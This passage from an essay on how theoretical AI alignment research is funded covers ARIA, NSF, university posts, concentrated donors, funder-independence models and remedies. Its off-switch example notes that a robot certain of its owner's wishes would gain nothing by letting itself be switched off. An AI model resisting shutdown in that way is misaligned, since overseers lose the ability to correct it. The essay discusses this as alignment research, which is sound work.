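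ARIA has paid 22 teams to develop the underlying theory. According to its published list, 16 are based at universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn. The other six are two independent researchers, a company, a small laboratory and two nonprofits. Many of the 22 teams use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics used to describe how parts combine into wholes, and some had probably never had a grant for AI safety before. ARIA has also funded 15 smaller projects outside the programme, with budgets of up to £500,000, according to its page on mathematics for safe AI.

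In November 2025 ARIA abandoned a central part of the plan, which was to give £18 million to a new nonprofit that would train AI systems to use the mathematical tools. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models had improved so quickly that they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple already thought that probably no team would win. When a colleague asked why they did not stop at once, Dalrymple agreed that they should, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision in a single call.

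ARIA cancelled the grant and moved the £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to the tools the theorists were helping to build. The decision was as fast and as personal as any that a private donor has made about MIRI or ARC, although public money is often thought to be slow but dependable. The theorists, whose contracts ARIA left unchanged, benefited from the move, but applicants for the cancelled grant lost months of work.

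ARIA has since moved further from its original aim. Nora Ammann, co-founder of PIBBSS, took over from Dalrymple and published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. The programme would instead help society withstand AI by verifying important software and machinery, beginning with cybersecurity. The change fits Ammann's earlier doubts about theory on its own.

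The tooling side of the programme, which includes the theory, had no money left to award by May. ARIA now accepts proposals only from teams that will build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles. By September, at least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Some may have finished on schedule, but ARIA has announced no new call for theory.

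### Smaller public grants

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) started the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. Its purpose was close to ARIA's, since NSF wanted researchers to show with high confidence that systems that learn, such as self-driving cars, would stay safe. NSF relied partly on the field's usual donor, running the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The first awards totalled $10.9 million.

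NSF also supports some alignment theory through its ordinary grants. Its CAREER scheme, for academics who do not yet have tenure, funds a $598,252 project at Cornell on what happens when the users of an AI system want different things. Developers usually train a model as if all its users had the same preferences. The project includes research on when disagreement between users can push the model into an unbalanced position. Another NSF grant funds research on what people mean when they say they prefer one AI output to another.

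CAREER awards last five years, so the Cornell grant is worth about $120,000 a year, enough for a doctoral student or two. The grant is small compared with Resolution's budget, but it lasts longer than any that AISI or CIFAR has described. It also does not depend on enthusiasm for alignment, because NSF's reviewers judge it against other computer science research. The work can continue for decades if reviewers rate later proposals as highly.

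Public funders more often organise AI research around its uses. In October 2026, UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced 20 Turing AI Fellows, whose subjects range from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety. Alignment theorists can apply for these fellowships, but they have to compete with applicants who promise practical benefits such as better medical treatment.

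Mixed funds continue to appear. In June 2026 ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind joined the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, to offer up to $10 million for research on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists four priorities. The science of agent networks could clearly include theoretical work, while the other three are mostly about building test environments, securing the agents' infrastructure and monitoring the agents.

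### What a university post provides

A professor's salary is probably the most lasting support for theory. A tenured professor can work on alignment for thirty years without asking a donor for money, even if others lose confidence in the work. Grants pay for things the salary does not cover, such as employing doctoral students or taking a term off teaching. When a grant ends, the professor keeps the job but may move to a subject that still has funding.

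University centres for alignment have depended on donors for this second layer. The best known is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million that year and about $11.4 million in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* describes an earlier private grant to Russell of $342,727 for work on how machines could learn what people want by observing them. So CHAI relies on some of the same donors as MIRI and ARC did, but its professors would still have jobs if those donors stopped giving.

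CHAI has produced theory on questions very close to MIRI's. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell analysed when a machine would let its owner switch it off. Suppose a robot can take an action with a 60 per cent chance of benefiting its owner by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of harming the owner by 10 units. The robot is designed to do whatever is best for the owner but does not know which case applies.

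- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, and the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot therefore does best by letting its owner control the switch. This result assumes that the owner knows which actions are good and that the robot remains uncertain about what the owner wants. A robot that was certain would gain nothing by waiting, and much of the later debate about this model has been over whether a very intelligent system would stay uncertain for long.

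Dragan's career shows how a university researcher could work on alignment before it was respectable. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) described spending eight years as a Berkeley professor working on alignment, at first through robotics, which was "an excuse to do alignment in the near term". Robots needed to understand what people wanted, so the work had an established field, with journals, experiments and jobs, that did not depend on anyone's views about superintelligence. By then, Dragan's former students had become professors at universities including MIT and Princeton and were running their own alignment groups, a form of growth that a nonprofit with five researchers cannot match.

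In the same talk, Dragan announced a move to industry because AI had become so much more capable. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, also left a university post. Tenure protects researchers from funders who change their minds, but it doesn't stop them from leaving if they believe the important work is happening elsewhere and little time is left to do it.

Donors and governments have sometimes supported the same professors in turn. Surya Ganguli of Stanford received Open Philanthropy funding for work on deep learning systems in 2022 and shared an AISI award in 2026. He and the physicist Eva Silverstein are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Today's methods make it hard to predict which of many possible models training will produce. Philanthropic money may thus have helped prepare some of the researchers governments now fund, although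 Ganguli was prominent long before either grant.

### Why some theory fits in a university and agent foundations does not

Academics can take up a new problem most easily when they can answer it with methods their colleagues already respect, such as those of complexity theory. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge with limited computing power could in principle settle far harder questions by watching two perfect debaters than by working alone. Complexity theorists had studied a similar situation since the 1980s, in which a weak verifier questions powerful provers who may be lying.

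The 2018 result assumed that the honest debater could do any amount of computation, which no real system can, and those theorists knew how to attack this gap. Researchers have since proposed better rules. The UK AI Security Institute lists several in its research agenda, including "doubly-efficient debate", under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation even if the dishonest one does far more. The institute asks theorists to find out when such methods are provably impossible and how large their errors can be. A young complexity theorist who proves a theorem about this can publish it at a normal conference and get credit from people with no interest in alignment.

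Learning theory and game theory also have a place in computer science departments that does not depend on alignment funding. Zhijing Jin of Toronto, one of the four researchers in the Canadian group, wants to use game theory to prove that AI agents working together will not benefit from certain kinds of misbehaviour. Economists have been proving such theorems about people and companies for more than seventy years.

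Agent foundations has no department of its own. Its questions are spread over logic, philosophy, probability and computer science, and much of the work is finding the right definitions. Academic venues do sometimes publish this work. MIRI's researchers presented logical induction at a conference on reasoning and knowledge in 2017, and Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein published a paper on decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. The self-modification result by Everitt and colleagues also came from a university. But these publications are infrequent, and a researcher needs to publish steadily to win a permanent post.

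Finding qualified judges is another difficulty. Before a university grants tenure, it normally asks senior people in the candidate's field whether the candidate's work is important. Open Philanthropy had struggled to find such people for MIRI's paper on self-verifying logic. A candidate who spent six years on the tiling problem would have to request letters either from friends or from people who had mostly never heard of the problem.

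The researchers may be partly to blame. MIRI kept some of its work secret and published much of the rest on web forums, where few professors would see it. Theorists who wanted academic support could have done more to show how their problems connected with existing ones, as Dragan did with robotics. Supporters of agent foundations answer that rewriting a problem to suit a journal can remove what made it important.

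The public grant closest to agent foundations is probably ARIA's award to Vanessa Kosoy, who uses learning theory to study what an ideal agent could know and how it could be made safe. Kosoy worked at a nonprofit, the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, rather than a university. The project was one of the seven that ARIA listed as closed by September 2026.

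## Does having few donors harm the research or protect it?

Having few donors probably does more harm than good, because one funder's mistake can leave a sound project with nowhere else to apply. A determined donor can also sustain unpopular research for years, but the researchers are protected by long, flexible funding, which a field with many donors can offer too.

### The single-buyer argument

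In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors argued that Coefficient Giving was close to being a monopsonist (the only buyer) in several fields, and that two funders of its size would be better than one twice as big. AI safety has about a dozen funders, but the adviser thought that counting them was misleading. The adviser's test was whether anyone else could become a group's main funder if the current one withdrew, and for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees, the adviser thought nobody could. Resolution has only one funder and would almost certainly fail this test.

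The adviser worried most that one programme officer, deciding under great uncertainty, can determine whether a group survives. Several people are more likely to make up for such a mistake if they work in separate organisations than if they share an office. A dominant funder also has trouble handling grants of every size, because the checks that make sense before a $100 million grant take too long for one of $100,000. Theory suffers from this more than most research because it usually starts small. In the discussion beneath *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann rated ideas on a scale of "readiness" and saw few places where a very early idea could develop until there was enough evidence to justify it to others.

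Groups that depend on one funder may also plan around its opinions. The adviser had attended strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Theorists may be especially tempted to adapt their work to a funder's preferences, because they can often recast a question about agency as one about the internals of a language model. It is hard to show that this has changed anyone's research. Ammann attributed PIBBSS's move towards experiments to disappointing results, not to funders' preferences, but people who have come to share a funder's preferences may sincerely find other work disappointing.

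Criticising a researcher's only funder is risky, or at least feels risky, but some people do it anyway. One reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* replied that the funder's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Public criticism shows only that some people feel free to speak, since nobody can count the grantees who kept quiet.

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Dustin Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic was likely to be worth billions when the company listed in November. Resolution's researchers therefore owe their jobs to a family whose fortune depends partly on Anthropic, whose methods they might prove unsafe. Moskovitz said that he and Cari Tuna had invested to promote safety, and he has worried publicly that AI is advancing too fast. His gift to MIRI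 shows that the investment has not stopped him from funding Anthropic's opponents.

Coefficient Giving agrees that AI safety needs more funders. It says it can typically point other donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants Good Ventures makes, partly because Good Ventures is poorly placed to support some areas and organisations. If that is right, relying on one foundation does large and measurable harm. The harm could be greater still, because the estimate leaves out any good projects that Coefficient Giving has wrongly rejected.

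### How much would more funders help?

A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that a sound but unusual project applies to n funders, each of which can pay for it alone and has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, they all refuse with probability 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one accepts is

P = 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

If each funder independently has a 20 per cent chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one will back it is 36 per cent with two funders and 67 per cent with five. Doubling the size of a single funder leaves the chance at 20 per cent. This is the simplest argument for having a second funder like Coefficient Giving instead of doubling the size of the first.

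Real funders talk to the same people and read the same websites. Suppose that in a fraction s of cases they all follow the same advice, so they all accept or all refuse, and in the remaining cases they decide independently. Then

P = 0.2s + (1 − s)(1 − 0.8ⁿ).

| Number of funders | Always independent | Shared advice in half of cases | Shared advice in four fifths of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
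| 2 | 36% | 28% | 23% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 29% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 34% |

Going from one funder to five adds 47 percentage points if the funders are independent, but only 9 if they share advice in four fifths of cases. With that much shared advice, even an unlimited number of funders could not raise the chance above 36 per cent, which two independent funders would reach. A field therefore gains more from a few funders who think differently than from many who think alike, and this holds for any figure similar to the 20 per cent used here as an illustration.

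AI safety's funders overlap a good deal. *July 2021*, a Long-Term Future Fund payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, says the fund received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2021, equal to about two thirds of the grants in that report. Different people would have assessed an applicant at each fund, but the money might have come from Tallinn in both cases.

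Lightcone Commons, a grant process that opened in 2026, shows that the number of donors in a field can grow faster than the range of opinions guiding their grants. Habryka (2026, *Lightcone Commons*) listed eight tentative funders for the first round, with about $24 million between them, including $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The effective number of funders was about 4, more than twice the figure for AI safety philanthropy as a whole in 2025. But the same person runs two of the eight, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Two of the first evaluators, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, had also been recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025.

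The process does preserve some independence, because nobody can veto another funder's grant. One convinced donor is therefore enough, as in the model.

More funders also means more chances for a harmful project to get funded. If each of five independent funders has a 5 per cent chance of backing one, the chance that at least one funder does so is 23 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The adviser who wanted two Coefficient Givings took it seriously, but expected fewer than fifteen large funders and thought they could consult one another. However, funders who talk each other out of harmful grants may also talk each other out of unusual ones. Except for work that might also speed up AI, the danger seems fairly small for theory, because most failed theoretical projects do little damage beyond wasting money.

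The model also leaves out the problem that funders wait for one another. Unlike an investor, who wants to buy into a good company early, a donor does better to come last, because others will then have paid and the donor can spend the money elsewhere. If this cut each funder's chance of supporting the project from 20 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of five funders would support it would fall from 67 to 41 per cent. Lightcone Commons tries to solve this by having funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would pay for the first $100,000 and another for the first $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

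Timaeus is the best example of small funders making a difference. Manifund's staff describe its funding history in *When you donate can matter more than where*. Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023, and SFF added $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient Giving made two larger grants in 2025 and then funded Resolution, about half of whose founders came from Timaeus. Jesse Hoogland said that the first grant let the group start months earlier. Manifund's staff were celebrating their own grant and chose one success in hindsight, so their account isn't neutral. But without those early funders, Coefficient Giving might have had a less experienced team to support in 2026.

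### What a patient patron can do

A donor with enough money can fund research without convincing anyone else. Open Philanthropy gave money to MIRI in 2016 although most of the experts it consulted were unimpressed, which an ordinary review panel would have been very unlikely to do. A donor can also decide within weeks, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* lists the ability to make big decisions quickly as something the organization wants to keep as it grows. And a donor can fund subjects that have no university department or journal.

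Scientists outside AI have long complained that review panels are too cautious. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and advised him to drop it. He got the grant, ignored the advice and spent nearly all his effort on the third project. It worked within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

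*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether such freedom helps more generally. It compared two ways of funding American biologists. A typical NIH grant lasted about three years, paid for a specified project and ended abruptly if the agency did not renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chose people instead of projects. Most of its appointments lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists who failed a review kept their funding for two more years while they looked for other support.

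Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The HHMI group already had better records, so a direct comparison would have been unfair. To adjust for this, they estimated how likely each scientist was to be appointed, given their past papers, funding, field and other traits. They left out 49 people with no good match and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

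| Outcome | Effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's worst earlier one | 35% more |

The HHMI scientists had more great successes and more flops, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. They also moved to newer topics. The two groups published at much the same rate for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five, so a funder who judged them after two years would have seen no benefit.

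The study has several weaknesses. It did not assign scientists to funders at random, and HHMI's judges may have been good at picking people who were about to do original work. HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets, and Azoulay and colleagues note that HHMI scientists did not publish more per dollar than the others. All the scientists in the study were exceptional, so the result may not hold for ordinary applicants. HHMI relied on leading scientists for detailed feedback, which would be hard to provide on a larger scale, and very few people in theoretical alignment research could give it. Citations are also a poor measure in a field that publishes much of its work on web forums.

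The HHMI study is also about grant terms, not the number of donors. HHMI was a patient patron that spent almost $700 million a year when NIH's budget was $28.4 billion, about forty times as much. Its scientists kept their university posts and could still apply to NIH, so those it dropped could seek funding there. In AI safety, the patron is also the largest funder. The study is good evidence for long grants and for trusting researchers to change direction, but not for having only one patron in a field.

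Patience is also harder to justify for a donor who expects superintelligence within three years and so cannot wait five for results. Such a donor might still copy HHMI's flexibility and tolerance of failure, which take no extra time.

### Is theory short of money because it is weak?

Donors may have given little to theory because they correctly judged it to be worth little. In late 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a guide for donors on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that Open Philanthropy considered most agent foundations work below its bar for funding, but added that the funder was "not infallible" and that some of the work might still deserve money.

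The strongest support for Open Philanthropy's judgement comes from people who wanted the research to succeed and knew it far better than an outside donor would. MIRI's leaders gave up on their agent foundations team while they could still afford it, and Ammann was disappointed by PIBBSS's early results.

Refusals from funders are weaker evidence, especially when the funders share advisers, because five refusals based on one person's opinion amount to only one. The reason for a refusal also matters. According to a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, a good group can remain short of money because its plans fall below the funder's bar, because it is in a queue that nobody has time to read, or because it has grown since its last grant and nobody has looked again. Only the first reason is evidence about the quality of the work. Funders could help outsiders tell neglect from a considered rejection by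 publishing how many theory proposals they turned down on merit and how many they never investigated.

A lack of results says less than it seems to, at least at first. Suppose that a donor gives a research programme even odds of being sound, that a sound programme produces a clearly important result in any given year with probability 0.15, and that a worthless one never does. After two years without a result, the donor should still put the chance that it is sound at

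0.85² / (0.85² + 1) ≈ 42%.

After ten years the figure is about 16 per cent, so a barren decade should change people's minds far more than one or two barren years, which should hardly matter. MIRI has worked on agent foundations since 2013, but the field has produced at least one result, logical induction, that impressed a respected outsider. Much of the disagreement is about whether that result is important for safety, which waiting longer won't settle.

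Projects that one funder rejected and another supported would be better evidence. If they did about as well as the first funder's own theory grants, its selection criteria were wrong, but if most produced nothing useful, it was probably right to reject them. Donors would have to keep records of rejected applicants and check on them years later, which few do publicly. Azoulay and colleagues had the same problem in biology, where they had no information on the candidates HHMI narrowly rejected.

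Reviewers who do not depend on the funders would also help. The Alignment Journal, a new journal on the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI, pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. A donor who cannot follow a proof can then read what a specialist thought of it. But the reviewers may not be complete outsiders. The journal's boards include Daniel Murfet and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, who all lead or have done research that such reviews would affect. Theorists in established fields such as statistics might be more independent, though they may know less about alignment.

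Resolution will test the third view more directly, because it has given a team of agent foundations researchers stable jobs and plenty of computing power. If, after several years, the team has produced nothing that other researchers can use, lack of money will no longer be a good excuse. People will argue about whether any success came from the money or from better AI models.

### Which remedies would work?

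Longer grants look like the best value. Suppose a funder has a 20 per cent chance of losing confidence in a project at each annual review. The project then has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five reviews. A second, independent funder that could pay for everything alone would raise this to 55 per cent. A single five-year grant would avoid the problem as long as the funder could still pay, but the funder would also keep paying for projects that deserve to end. HHMI's two further years of support are a sensible compromise, and similar support would have suited the theorists who left MIRI in 2024 with no funding arranged.

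Endowments give more protection, but they are expensive. Research on the scale of ARC's in 2024 costs $3.3 million a year. An organisation that spends 4 per cent of its endowment a year would need about $83 million to pay for it, while funding it directly for five years would cost $16.5 million. A donor who expects the decisive years to come soon has little reason to leave most of the money invested. An endowment protects an organisation but not necessarily its line of research, as MIRI's change of direction shows.

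New grantmakers would do most to reduce dependence on one family, and Anthropic's listing could pay for several. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Giving away 5 per cent of that each year would come to $5.6 billion, more than five times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money will reach researchers soon.

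These donors would be less independent than one might expect from their number. Two of Anthropic's seven co-founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI. They may have changed their minds since, but theorists who hope for a fresh opinion could end up asking some of the same people. New foundations would be more useful to theory if they hired mathematicians and computer scientists from outside the usual group of advisers to choose the grants.

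More grantmakers can mean more paperwork. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, gives the example of a fellowship that pays one researcher for a year and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together, the applications take more working time than the fellowship funds. According to Lightcone Commons, applicants often have to rewrite one proposal for dozens of funders. A shared application, like the one it offers, saves that work without forcing the funders to agree.

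Prizes let researchers choose their own methods, and the judge can see the work before paying for it. Max Harms, who runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, awarded $27,000 in July 2026 and $48,000 in September to about two dozen researchers. For the awards described in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms 2026), he deliberately passed over famous theorists, including Christiano and Soares, in favour of less established people. The largest new award described there, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a method of building goals that allow later changes. Harms admits that the choices reflect one person's opinion. The average was about $3,000 a person, so the prizes encourage researchers who already have an income but cannot replace a salary.

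A related idea is to repay early donors. If a large funder later supports a group, part of its grant would reimburse the group's first donors, who could then fund another new project. This would reward small funders for acting quickly. But a small funder that wanted its money back would start by guessing what Coefficient Giving will like, which would make it less independent. Repayment would work better if several large funders took part, or if a panel judged the research itself.

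Public co-funding does not depend on a donor's fortune, but governments also change their plans, as the dropped second round of the Alignment Project shows. Private partners can also influence what public money supports. The US National Science Foundation has put $17.25 million into the Moonshots programme of the Laude Institute, which a technology investor founded. A committee chooses eight teams and gives each $250,000 for six months, and the teams then compete for a multi-year award of $10 million. Bak-Coleman, a vocal critic of the government's wider science policy, argues that the topics favour what the industry wants.

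Whether having few donors harms or protects the research depends largely on who chooses the projects. In the Alignment Project, companies helped fund the work but government researchers ran the selection, and theory did fairly well. Theorists would gain most from a public partner that kept control of the selection and promised money for at least five years.
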